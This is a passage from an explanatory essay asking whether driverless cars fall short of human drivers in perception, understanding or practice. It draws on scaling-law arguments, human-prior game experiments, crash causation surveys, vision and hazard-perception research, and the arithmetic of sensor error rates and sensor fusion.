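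The essay's author conceded in reply that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. The larger program would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. Two years of non-stop driving is 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the practice in Byrnes's example but only about a fifth of the hours that a 16-year-old has been awake. If the guess is right, software that starts from nothing could learn to drive from less total experience than a person has had by 16.

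#### What the next skill costs

In his essay, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the 16 years in which the teenager developed physical intuition.

A rough calculation supports this for Tesla. Someone awake for 14 hours a day accumulates about 82,000 waking hours by the age of 16. At an average of 30 mph, Tesla's 10 billion supervised miles come to 333 million hours, about 4,000 times the teenager's total. Waymo's rider-only miles come to about 9 million hours, or 110 times the teenager's total, although its billions of simulated miles would raise that ratio considerably. The calculation counts an hour in a playground the same as an hour on the road and assumes that the companies needed every mile.

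Patel's argument about additional skills doesn't depend on such conversions. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but a language model trained on trillions of words still needs hundreds of experts to write examples and grading criteria for each new professional skill. It may also attempt every practice task hundreds or thousands of times. If general prior learning were enough to make the next skill easy to learn, these models should need much less instruction and practice.

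The LessWrong essay partly answers this argument by noting that language models can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, so prior learning does make some new skills easier to learn. Patel's evidence also comes from office work, and driving may be different. Still, his argument shows that broad prior learning doesn't automatically produce a quick learner.

Patel argues that evolution isn't a substitute for training because the genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to store anything like the parameters of a large AI model, which take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings for learning and good goals to learn from, and that the learning happens after birth. That would mean evolution supplied less ready-made vision than Sutskever thinks, though a genome doesn't need to store a finished visual system if it can make one develop quickly.

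Patel also disputes that a larger network could close the gap. He relies on a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. A larger network reduces only the middle term. Patel starts with a model that divides its computing budget optimally between size and data. Even making that model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs for the same error by a factor of only about ten. He thinks people are thousands to millions of times more efficient with data.

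However, the tenfold limit applies only to a model that starts with that balance. A network small enough to fit in a car and trained on billions of miles of data is probably far from it. Suppose its small size contributes four times as much to the error as its limited data does. If β is 0.28, as DeepMind originally estimated, removing the size limit would cut the data needed by a factor of about 300. Patel's calculation therefore doesn't rule out the size explanation for cars. But the formula describes language models, and neither essay shows that driving software follows it.

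### Disguising familiar objects

Researchers can't raise a teenager without knowledge of the world, but they can make that knowledge useless in a video game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and opens a door. They told players only the controls and asked them to finish as quickly as possible. They then changed the game's appearance but not its rules or layout, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

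| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background patterns hid which surfaces could support or be climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Hidden surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
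| Plain blocks, hidden among many decoy blocks of different colours | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues above about objects and surfaces were missing | 20 | 40 |

Prior knowledge made people about eleven times faster. It helped them work out what to do as well as what to avoid. Nearly everyone collected the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so when the key and door were plain blocks. Many players of the hardest version gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing.

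These results support LeCun's view that prior knowledge makes learning faster, but they don't clearly show that understanding matters more than perception. Knowing that spikes are dangerous is general understanding, much like knowing what a burning vehicle might do. Picking out an object from its background, or noticing that two surfaces match, is closer to perception. Adding decoy blocks or making every surface look different added about three minutes to players' times, compared with the versions those changes built on. Reducing the original objects to plain blocks added two and a half. The experiment can't fully separate understanding from perception, because a player who can't tell what is an object can't use any knowledge about objects.

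Dubey and colleagues used a game-playing program to check whether the disguised versions were simply harder to look at. The full game was too difficult for the program, so they used a smaller one, which people had finished in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when new textures hid the meaning of its objects. The program learned by trial and error with a reward for curiosity. It needed about four million actions with or without the new textures, which is about 37 hours of continuous play, according to MIT Technology Review. Hiding the meaning of objects, their distinctness or what they could support made no significant difference to the program. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the time it needed, probably because its convolutional network already treats similar-looking things alike.

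Even the people who lost every visual clue finished a harder game in 20 minutes. They still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. That knowledge could explain some of their remaining advantage over the program, and so could a better way of learning.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. When the researchers placed a princess in a simple game with hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A driver who relies on what usually happens can make a similar mistake.

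### Giving a program the knowledge people have

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the reverse experiment. Their program, EMPA, has built-in concepts of objects, agents and goals. Its possible rules include that some things stay still while others chase or flee, and that things may push, destroy or pick up one another when they touch. In a new game, it has to work out which of these rules apply.

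EMPA keeps the set of rules that best explains what it has observed. It deliberately brings together kinds of objects it hasn't yet seen touch, then plans its moves by simulating them under its current rules. The researchers compared it with 300 people, 20 per game, on 90 simple games that used plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable pictures. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step taken.

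EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two thirds of them. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program without such built-in ideas, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where players push boxes into holes to reach a key, the typical person and EMPA both won all five levels within 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps to win the first two levels and never won the others.

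This looks like strong support for general understanding, and it does show that the right prior knowledge can make a machine learn about as fast as a person. But EMPA is given a list of the objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to see them, just like a driver with perfect perception in a simulator. The games also fit its built-in ideas unusually well, because they are all written in the small description language that EMPA uses to represent rules. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that match less closely, and a city street would be a hard test.

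EMPA's success also depended on how it used these ideas to learn and plan, as well as on having them. When the researchers replaced its purposeful exploration with mostly random moves, or removed parts of its planning method, it failed many games about as often as DDQN did.

Commenters on the LessWrong essay disagreed about the EMPA result. One thought it irrelevant to the data needs of deep learning, because EMPA isn't a deep-learning system. Another replied that it shows the human advantage is prior knowledge, since an ordinary learning method with the right prior knowledge can match people. The second reading is fair for these games, but EMPA's approach isn't entirely ordinary, because its planner and explorer also rely on specially designed methods.

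Software can also learn quickly without built-in human knowledge. The LessWrong essay describes EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns its own world model of each game and plans with it. After about two hours of play per game, its median score on 26 Atari games was 29% above the human benchmark. It still scored below people on 11 of them, often far below. In a detective game called Private Eye, it scored 100 points, while people scored nearly 70,000. Human knowledge helps most in games like this, which offer few rewards along the way and require a player to guess what is worth exploring.

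### What a learner brings to the first lesson

Teenagers can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so they must bring something valuable to their first lesson. This doesn't prove that general understanding matters most, because they arrive with trained eyes, knowledge of objects and people, a sense of when things are going badly, and possibly a better way of learning, all together. The road also helps them, since engineers designed its signs, lights and lanes for human eyes and reactions.

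LeCun therefore needs separate evidence to conclude from teenagers' fast learning that cars lack a world model. The most important evidence would come from driving systems given perfect perception and from models with general knowledge. If perfect information were enough to drive well, Sutskever's example of a five-year-old would be a better guide to what cars lack.

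## What makes human drivers safe: eyesight, judgement or practice?

Decades of research on why people crash offer another test of the three explanations. If good driving depends mostly on eyesight, people with sharp eyes should crash less, and most crashes should involve something the driver couldn't see. If it depends more on understanding the scene, crashes should often happen because drivers misread things in plain view. If it depends on practice, new drivers should do badly even though most have excellent eyesight and know nearly as much about the world as other adults.

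### What goes wrong before a crash

NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) is the main American evidence on how crashes begin. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to crash scenes, often before the police had cleared them, to examine the vehicles and the road and to question drivers and witnesses. The survey covers 5,471 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million. Each crash damaged at least one car so badly that it had to be towed.

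For each crash, the investigators normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) reports that they assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes. NHTSA warns that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault, although people often quote the 94% figure as the share of crashes that drivers cause. The critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain. If a driver with worn tyres slides off a sharp bend that has no warning sign, the investigators might record "too fast for curve", although a sign or better tyres could also have prevented the crash. NHTSA acknowledges that the choice can be subjective.

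When the investigators chose a driver's error as the critical reason, the errors broke down as follows:

| Type of error | Share | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Did not look, or looked but did not see (20.3%); distraction inside the car (10.7%); distraction outside it (3.8%); daydreaming and similar inattention (3.2%) |
| Decision | 34% | Too fast for conditions (8.4%); too fast for a curve (4.9%); false assumption about what someone else would do (4.5%); illegal manoeuvre (3.8%); misjudged gap or speed (3.2%) |
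| Performance | 10% | Overcorrecting (4.9%); poor steering control (4.7%) |
| Non-performance | 7% | Asleep (3.2%); heart attack or other physical impairment (2.4%) |
| Other or unknown | 8% | |

Recognition errors are the largest group, but in most of these cases the driver's attention failed, and better eyesight would not have helped. Investigators gave glare, blocked views, fog, rain or snow as the critical reason in fewer than 1% of crashes. That figure understates the role of these conditions, because a driver who goes too fast in fog may count as having made a decision error. The survey also left out crashes between midnight and 6 am. Even so, it suggests that drivers hit things they could have seen much more often than things they couldn't.

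The survey is a poorer guide to how much understanding matters, because it covers only crashes. It leaves out the times when a ball rolled into the street, the driver slowed down and nothing happened. False assumptions about other people account for only 4.5% of the critical reasons attributed to drivers, which could mean that predicting others matters little in driving or that people are very good at it.

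### How many crashes could better sensing prevent?

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used the same survey in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* to estimate what driverless cars would gain from better senses alone. They assumed that every vehicle drove itself, saw better than people and could never be drunk, ill or asleep, but otherwise made the same mistakes as human drivers.

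If driverless cars perceived perfectly and were never incapacitated but otherwise made the same errors as people, they would avoid the 10% of crashes that involved an incapacitated driver and the 23% in which the drivers' only errors were in sensing or perceiving. The other 67% could still happen. Errors in planning and deciding contributed to 41% of crashes, poor execution to 23% and wrong predictions to 17%. These figures overlap because some crashes involved more than one kind of error.

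The 23% is a generous estimate of the share of crashes that better sensors could prevent, because it includes crashes caused by distraction as well as poor visibility, as IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains. A car with ordinary cameras that monitored the road constantly would prevent some of these crashes too.

Much of the 41%, however, has little to do with understanding. Speeding contributed to 23% of all crashes and illegal manoeuvres to 15%. Most drivers who speed know it is dangerous and do it anyway, so knowing more about the world would not stop them. A car that obeys the speed limit avoids this mistake without understanding why the limit exists.

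The industry group Partners for Automated Vehicle Education objected to the study, arguing that about 72% of the crashes were avoidable if those caused by speeding and breaking traffic laws were also counted, according to the technology site Fudzilla. The two sides disagree more about how companies will program their cars than about the crashes. Mueller and colleagues point out that riders may want to go faster than is safe, and that designers will have to put safety ahead of riders' wishes when they conflict. The petition about Tesla's robotaxis speeding in school zones suggests that this is a real concern.

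The industry group seems to have been closer to the truth, at least about Waymo, whose cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Better sensing and sobriety would bring a reduction of only a third. The two figures cover different kinds of crash on different roads, but Waymo's cars probably also avoid many crashes caused by people's choices.

### How well does eyesight predict crashes?

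Licensing authorities test visual acuity, the ability to make out fine detail, usually by asking applicants to read small letters on a chart. Acuity predicts crashes poorly. Rubin, Ng and colleagues (2007), in *A Prospective, Population-Based Study of the Role of Visual Impairment*, tested the vision of 1,801 drivers aged 65 to 84 in and around Salisbury, Maryland, and followed their crash records until the end of 1997, by which time 120 had crashed.

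The researchers report hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which drivers in two groups have their first crash. A ratio of 1 means the rates are the same, and a ratio of 2 means one group's rate is twice the other's.

| What the driver had lost | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity: needs letters twice as large | 1.16 | 0.77 to 1.68 |
| Acuity in dim light: needs letters twice as large | 1.06 | 0.75 to 1.46 |
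| Stereo vision: fails the depth test | 1.44 | 0.88 to 2.26 |
| Useful field of view: 40 points worse out of 90 | 2.12 | 1.32 to 3.39 |

Only the last result is statistically significant. The useful field of view is the area in which a person can notice and locate something while also attending to something else. The test has three parts. First, a small drawing appears briefly in the middle of a screen, and the driver says whether it is a car or a truck. Next, the driver does this while also locating a second vehicle away from the centre. In the last part, the second vehicle is hidden among triangles. The second part, which measures divided attention, was the best predictor of crashes. *Visual processing impairment and risk of motor vehicle crash among older adults* (Owsley, Ball and colleagues, 1998) had similarly found that older drivers with a 40% smaller useful field of view were 2.2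 times as likely to crash over the next three years.

Other research broadly agrees that acuity matters little. *Associations between vision impairment and vision-related interventions on crash risk* (Nguyen, Di Tanna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 28 studies of acuity and crashes, and 19 of them found no link, although combining the five most comparable studies gave a 21% higher risk for drivers with poor acuity. Drivers with poor contrast sensitivity, which makes it hard to pick out a grey coat against a grey road, had a 40% higher risk in two studies, and drivers with gaps in their field of vision had a 51% higher risk in four. An Iranian study, *Abnormal Visual Function*, compared drivers at fault in a crash with the other drivers involved, who had been on the same road at the same time. The two groups had similar acuity, but 16% of the drivers at fault had gaps in the vision of both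 eyes, compared with 8% of the others.

These findings don't show that drivers can do without good eyesight, because the studies compare people who see well enough to drive with people who see slightly better. Very few people with really poor sight drive. In Salisbury, people with acuity worse than 20/40 were about twice as likely not to drive. When vision is bad enough, improving it seems to help a lot. In the three studies that Nguyen and colleagues combined, cataract surgery cut crash risk by 45%, though the results varied widely.

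Rubin and colleagues also found that drivers who were slightly troubled by glare crashed less than those who weren't troubled at all, and that the risk rose only beyond a certain point. They couldn't explain this. Perhaps people who notice a mild problem drive more carefully. Adjusting for reduced mileage, giving up night driving and avoiding unfamiliar places didn't change the result, but those adjustments relied on what drivers said about their habits, and would not have captured someone who slowed down when the sun was low.

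### Looking without seeing

Some drivers look straight at a hazard and still drive into its path, causing what researchers call "looked but failed to see" crashes. Afterwards they often say that the other person appeared out of nowhere, and *The illusion of absence* compares the experience to a magic trick in which something only seems to materialise. Motorcyclists are frequent victims. In Britain, more than a quarter of fatal motorcycle crashes involve another road user moving into the motorcyclist's path, typically at a junction.

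The usual explanation is that the driver looked at the motorcycle without paying attention to it. Another is that small objects seem further away than large ones, so drivers overestimate how much time they have. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, added a third explanation after three experiments in a driving simulator, a complete car inside a dome with a 360-degree screen. Drivers approached a crossroads with one vehicle coming from each side at 30 mph, between 25 and 95 metres away, so the vehicles would arrive in about two to seven seconds.

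In some runs of the first experiment, the screen went blank just as the driver reached the junction, and the driver had to name the approaching vehicles and point to where they had been. Thirty drivers took this test, and each faced a motorcycle three times. They failed to mention the motorcycle on 14 of those 90 occasions. They failed to mention a car only four times, although cars appeared far more often, and a large vehicle twice.

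The later experiments tested drivers who had decided to pull out in front of the approaching vehicles. They still failed to report some motorcycles, often after looking directly at them. How long they had looked at a motorcycle did not affect whether they reported it, but they were more likely to leave it out if they then looked around more and took longer to pull out. Robbins and colleagues suggest that these drivers did see the motorcycle, and that new information then pushed it out of short-term memory. This explanation fits the eye movements, though it is hard to rule out that some drivers never fully registered the motorcycle.

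In both versions, light from the motorcycle reached the driver's eye, but the information was lost between the eye and the decision, so neither is a failure of eyesight.

### Why people miss hazards they don't expect

Drivers' expectations affect what they notice. In *Safety in numbers*, Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014) had people look out for buses and motorcycles in a driving simulator. Half of them met many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half met the reverse. Each group was quicker to detect the vehicle it met more often.

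Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested the same idea with dashboard-camera footage of real hazards, such as animals in the road or a car ahead braking suddenly. Licensed drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second, said whether each contained a hazard, and were then told whether they were right. They missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when only 4% did. In a further experiment, drivers missed 36.6% of the hazards when 10% of the clips contained one, and 56.9% when 1% did.

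Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for this. A driver might become worse at telling dangerous clips from safe ones, or might simply demand stronger evidence before calling a clip dangerous. If H is the share of hazards the driver reports and F is the share of safe clips wrongly reported as dangerous, then:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A high sensitivity, d′, means that the driver separates the two kinds of clip well, and a high criterion, c, means that the driver is reluctant to report a hazard. When hazards became rare, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. The drivers could still tell the clips apart about as well as before (d′ went from 2.31 to 2.53), but they needed stronger evidence to report a hazard (c rose from 0.24 to 0.99).

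This is partly rational. If a share p of clips contains a hazard, the best policy is to report one only when the evidence is at least this many times likelier with a hazard than without:

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half the clips are dangerous and 24 when 4% are. On a real road, a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm usually means a needless tap on the brake. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the threshold at 4% drops from 24 to 0.24, so the driver should brake even when the evidence leans against a hazard. In the experiment, both mistakes produced the same message on the screen, so the results may exaggerate how often drivers on a real road miss rare hazards. However, a follow-up, *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found that people reported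 hazards less often when they were rare, at every level of danger.

Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half of the drivers in one experiment that people tend to miss rare hazards and urged them to watch for these, but they missed about as many as the other drivers. Removing the feedback after each clip did help. Without it, drivers missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Drivers who got feedback seem to have learned from it that hazards were rare and adjusted accordingly. Drivers on the road get a weaker form of this feedback each time they brake and then find that they didn't need to.

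### Anticipating a hazard

Expectation can also help drivers by drawing their attention to danger before it develops. Researchers measure this skill with video tests, and *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception* used one to study medicinal cannabis users. People watch real traffic filmed from the driver's seat and click on another road user as soon as they predict a conflict that will require slowing down or changing course. Their score is their average response time over 30 clips. Half of those clips came from an earlier 30-clip test, on which scores predicted how often people braked heavily in everyday driving, so the skill seems to matter outside the laboratory.

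New drivers do worse than experienced ones on many such tests, though they apparently spot hazards about as quickly. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* cites several studies in which young new drivers looked at the hazard about as soon as experienced drivers did but took longer to respond. Drivers also respond faster when they judge a hazard to be riskier. A new driver may notice a man at the kerb as early as an experienced driver does, but take longer to conclude that he is about to step out.

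Response times depend both on how quickly drivers predict a conflict and on whether they think it serious enough to click on. People who meet hazards every day may stop treating them as remarkable. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, therefore tried a format called "What happens next?" with 54 new and 47 experienced drivers. The screen goes black just as a hazard is developing, and the driver answers questions about it, so a correct prediction counts whether or not the driver finds the hazard alarming.

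Better anticipation probably prevents crashes. Britain added a hazard perception test to its licensing process, and *Hazard Perception and Prediction test for walking, riding a bike* cites an estimate that this reduced crashes other than those at low speed. The test may have done this by teaching learners to look further ahead, or by delaying the licences of those who were bad at it. So even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that people can learn anticipation quickly from a screen.

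### Are people good drivers after 20 hours?

LeCun's 20 hours are roughly enough to learn to drive, but becoming a safe driver takes much longer. People aged 16 to 25 made up 29% of the drivers in NHTSA's survey, more than any other ten-year age band. The survey didn't record how far each age group drives, so we can't calculate a crash rate per mile from this figure. We also can't tell from it whether the young drivers crashed because of inexperience or youth.

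Researchers can separate the effects of age and experience by comparing people of different ages who have been licensed for the same time, and people of the same age who got their licences at different times. They can also follow new drivers month by month. Crash rates are highest in the first months of driving alone, then drop steeply. People mature little in six months, so most of the early improvement must come from practice or from learning which situations to avoid. Youth also matters, because teenagers take more risks and are more likely to have friends in the car.

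Twenty hours of lessons at 30 mph cover 600 miles. A new driver who drives 10,000 miles a year passes that total in about three weeks and reaches 30,000 miles, fifty times as much, after three years. The 30,000 miles are a fairer measure of the practice behind a reasonably safe human driver, but Waymo's cars have still driven about 9,000 times that distance without anyone at the wheel.

General understanding of the world doesn't seem to be enough to make a driver safe. A 17-year-old already knows that children chase balls, that wet roads are slippery and that a man looking at his phone may step off the kerb, but new drivers still react to hazards more slowly than experienced ones. Practice seems to teach them which of the things they know matters at a given moment, and how urgently. They need only tens of thousands of miles to learn this, probably because they start with that general knowledge.

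### How much of this applies to machines?

People rely heavily on knowing what to expect when they look for hazards, partly because they can attend to very little at once. A driver has to choose where to look, so it helps to know that children come out from between parked cars. A driverless car's cameras and lidar cover all directions at once. Its computer still has limited capacity, but the car doesn't have to look away from the left side of a junction to check the right, and its software can keep track of a motorcycle it saw three seconds ago. Distraction, inattention and sleep account for about 21% of drivers' critical reasons in the survey, and software has none of these problems. Expectation therefore partly makes up for a human weakness that driverless cars don't share.

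Drivers also need judgement to decide what a hazard means, which no sensor can do. New drivers lose time on this step after they notice a hazard. Software has to do it too. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software at first struggled to identify her at the side of the road, according to IIHS. Once it had identified her, it still didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car, and it then failed to take the right evasive action. Better sensing would have addressed only the first of these failures.

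Software can also develop a bias against reporting rare hazards, similar to that of human drivers. A network that learns from ordinary driving sees very few of them, and its training corrects it after every example, much like the feedback that made Kosovicheva's participants miss more hazards. If the training penalises all mistakes equally, the network will learn to report a rare hazard only when the evidence is strong. The participants missed far fewer hazards when hazards were common, and engineers can likewise show a network rare hazards far more often than it would meet them on the road. They can also penalise misses more heavily or lower the threshold for braking. These changes cause more false alarms and needless braking.

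Of the findings about human drivers, the weak link between eyesight and crashes carries over least to driverless cars. It holds among people who have passed an eye test or at least judged themselves fit to drive, and nearly all of them see well enough for ordinary roads. A car's sensors can fall below that standard in bad weather or low sun, conditions in which a human driver who saw that poorly would be expected to pull over.

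## How hard is it to see reliably in rare conditions?

The strongest case for the perception explanation starts from how often a driverless car has to look.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Driving a million miles at 30 mph takes about 33,000 hours. Software that processes ten frames (full sets of sensor readings) a second would process 1.2 billion frames in that time. If it overlooked something in one frame in 10,000, which would be an excellent score on a benchmark, it would make 120,000 errors. Human drivers have about four police-reported crashes over the same distance, by the Insurance Institute's count. If every error led to a crash, the software could make no more than one error in 300 million frames to match them, and fewer than one in 50 billion to match their rate of fatal crashes.

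Ordinary test sets are far too small to check such rates. To show with 95% confidence that errors occur in fewer than one frame in 300 million, engineers would need about 900 million checked frames, or 750,000 miles of driving, without a single error. A perfect score on 100,000 frames shows only that the rate is below about one in 33,000.

Most perception errors are harmless because nothing is in the way or the software finds the object again a tenth of a second later. An error is dangerous when the software misses a hazard until the car can no longer avoid it.

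### Why errors come in runs

Driverless cars carry information from one frame to the next. The software estimates each object's position and speed, predicts where it should appear next, and matches new detections to those predictions. If it fails to detect a cyclist for two frames, it keeps the cyclist on its list and updates their position using their last known speed. It can also combine several weak detections if they line up along a plausible path.

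If misses were independent from one frame to the next, tracking would almost solve the problem. At ten frames per second, software that misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames would have a 0.1¹⁰ chance, or one in 10 billion, of missing them for a whole second.

But whatever makes the system miss an object in one frame usually persists into the next. The position of the sun and the pedestrian's dark coat don't change between frames, and a network that fails to recognise an odd trailer gets an almost identical image a tenth of a second later. Suppose the average miss rate is still 10%, but after one missed frame there is a 90% chance of missing the next. The chance of ten misses in a row is then 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about one in 26.

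In real driving data, a hazard that a driverless car misses seems to stay missed for some time. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled how failures in a driverless car lead to crashes, using a method for estimating the length of a miss from recorded driving data. Their values imply that an overlooked hazard stays overlooked for an average of 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections and 2.9 seconds in slow driving at them. At ten frames a second, that is 8 to 29 frames in a row. At 15 metres per second, where their "fast" category begins, a car covers 12 metres in 0.8 seconds.

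Tracking also can't help with an object that the software has never detected, and it can delay braking. The software sometimes detects objects that aren't there, as well as missing real ones. Requiring three detections in a row before braking removes many of these false detections, but it delays the response to real hazards by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels nearly three metres.

### What each sensor can and cannot detect

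In *Sensor Fusion* (2017), Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan compared car sensors with the human eye. The ratings and ranges below come from that paper, and the detail at 100 metres follows from its angular resolutions.

| | Human eye | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical range | 1,000 m by day, 75 m at night | 150 m | 200 m | 250 m |
| Finest detail at 100 m | 3.5 cm | Varies widely | 17 cm | 0.9 to 9 m |
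| Detecting an object | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Identifying it | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Judging its distance | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Poor weather | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Darkness | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |

Sensors have improved since. By 2024, Waymo was advertising overlapping views up to 500 metres away, according to CleanTechnica's *New Waymo Driver* (2024). Different sensors' relative strengths have changed less, because they depend largely on the physics of each sensor.

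Glare hurts cameras most. Low sun or oncoming headlights can saturate part of an image, so the software gets no information from that area. The eye handles a wider range of brightness, and a driver can lower the visor or move their head. Waymo (2026) says its newest cameras pick out details in deep shadow even when high beams shine straight at them, but it gives no error rates. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so lighting hardly affects them. Both can detect a truck stopped in front of a setting sun, though they can't read the colour of a traffic light.

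Fog scatters light, which reduces contrast for both eyes and cameras. It also weakens lidar, because droplets reflect some of each laser pulse back before it reaches anything solid. Radar waves are much longer than a droplet is wide, so they pass through almost unaffected, but radar captures only coarse detail. It may detect something large 100 metres ahead without showing whether it is one vehicle or two, which is enough reason to slow down but a poor basis for steering around it. Waymo (2019) acknowledged that in some conditions neither humans nor machines should drive.

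Heavy rain scatters light too, and trucks throw up spray that can hide the vehicles around them. Reflections on a wet road obscure lane markings for both eyes and cameras, and lidar may not make up for this. Waymo redesigned its latest lidar partly to detect objects through spray on freeways, and wrote new radar software for rain and snow.

Snow is a different problem because it covers the road itself. Lidar and radar may still detect the car ahead, but no sensor on the car can detect a painted line under ten centimetres of snow. People follow the tracks of earlier cars and guess where the kerb is. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), its software also takes cues from other road users, distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road, and slows down when it detects the tyres losing grip. Waymo had by then driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, including in Michigan's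 Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. That is enough to collect examples but far too little to measure safety, because at the human rate 50,000 miles would produce about 0.2 police-reported crashes.

A dirty lens can blind a camera even on a clear day. A raindrop on a windscreen blurs a small patch of the driver's view, but the same drop on a camera lens may cover much of the image, and a driverless car has no driver to wipe it off. Waymo fits its sensors with heaters and automatic cleaning to deal with problems such as ice and insects on Texas roads (Waymo, 2024). Radar can sit behind a body panel, which protects it from most dirt, though thick snow or ice can still block it.

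Driverless cars usually have the advantage over human drivers in the dark. Schoettle estimates that a driver using ordinary low beams can see a pedestrian about 75 metres away, which is enough to stop from 53 mph on a dry road or 37 mph on a wet one. Many people drive faster than that at night. With a radar range of 250 metres and a shorter reaction time, a driverless car could stop from 130 mph in the dry and 90 mph in the wet. The driverless car's figures are upper limits, because they assume that it can determine from the first radar echo that it must stop.

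Cameras, lidar and radar all fail to detect hidden objects, and Schoettle's diagrams show that just two vehicles, one ahead and one alongside, can block much of a driverless car's view. People have a slight advantage because they can sometimes see through the windows of the car in front, though a good camera could do the same. Waymo's microphones can often locate a siren before the ambulance comes into view. Radio links between cars would work around corners, but they would reveal only vehicles that carry the equipment, not children or fallen trees.

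Failures to recognize objects that were absent from the training data are the hardest to attribute to sensors. A network that has learned to find cars, cyclists and pedestrians in camera images may overlook a sofa in the road. Lidar helps because it measures a solid object's shape even when the software can't identify the object. But the shape alone may not show whether a cardboard box is empty or full of tools. Schoettle, drawing on a long tradition of comparing people with machines, judges people better at interpreting ambiguous patterns like these.

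### How much does a second sensor help?

Engineers combine sensors because their weaknesses differ. Suppose that each of two sensors misses a hazard once in 10,000 encounters, so p = 0.0001. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same hazard is:

P(both miss) = p² = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that a share β of each sensor's misses has a cause that also defeats the other sensor. The chance becomes:

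P(both miss) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

If β is just 1%, the first term is one in a million and the second is about one in 100 million, so shared failures make the pair a hundred times less reliable than the simple calculation suggests. Making each sensor ten times as reliable would cut joint misses a hundredfold if failures were independent, but only about tenfold if 1% of them still shared a cause.

The main reason to use different kinds of sensor is therefore to keep β small. Low sun can blind two forward cameras at once, but not a camera and a radar. But some problems can still defeat the whole system. Freezing slush can cover all the sensors, a parked van can block their view, and if a single network interprets all their readings, a gap in its training can make it miss a sofa that every sensor detected.

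The formula also assumes that the car responds if either sensor reports a hazard. That rule makes misses rarer because it multiplies the two sensors' miss rates together, but it adds their false alarm rates. If each sensor falsely reports one object every thousand miles, the car reacts needlessly twice in that distance. If the car instead waits until both sensors agree, false alarms become very rare, but the car misses a hazard whenever either sensor does, so the miss rate is double that of a single sensor, or one in 5,000.

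### The dispute over cameras alone

Elon Musk's main argument against lidar and radar is that sensors can disagree. According to the Chinese motoring column 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, he argues that conflicting readings confuse the system, and that this ambiguity adds more risk than the extra sensor removes. Tesla had developed its own high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars before dropping it.

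The argument against combining sensors that can disagree is reasonable for crude software that has to pick one sensor and ignore the other. It is weaker for a network that learns from all the readings together, which can learn to rely more on radar in fog and more on cameras for traffic lights. A car can also slow down when its sensors disagree, which delays it by a few seconds. Simulator tests that remove one sensor at a time can measure the benefit of each sensor more directly.

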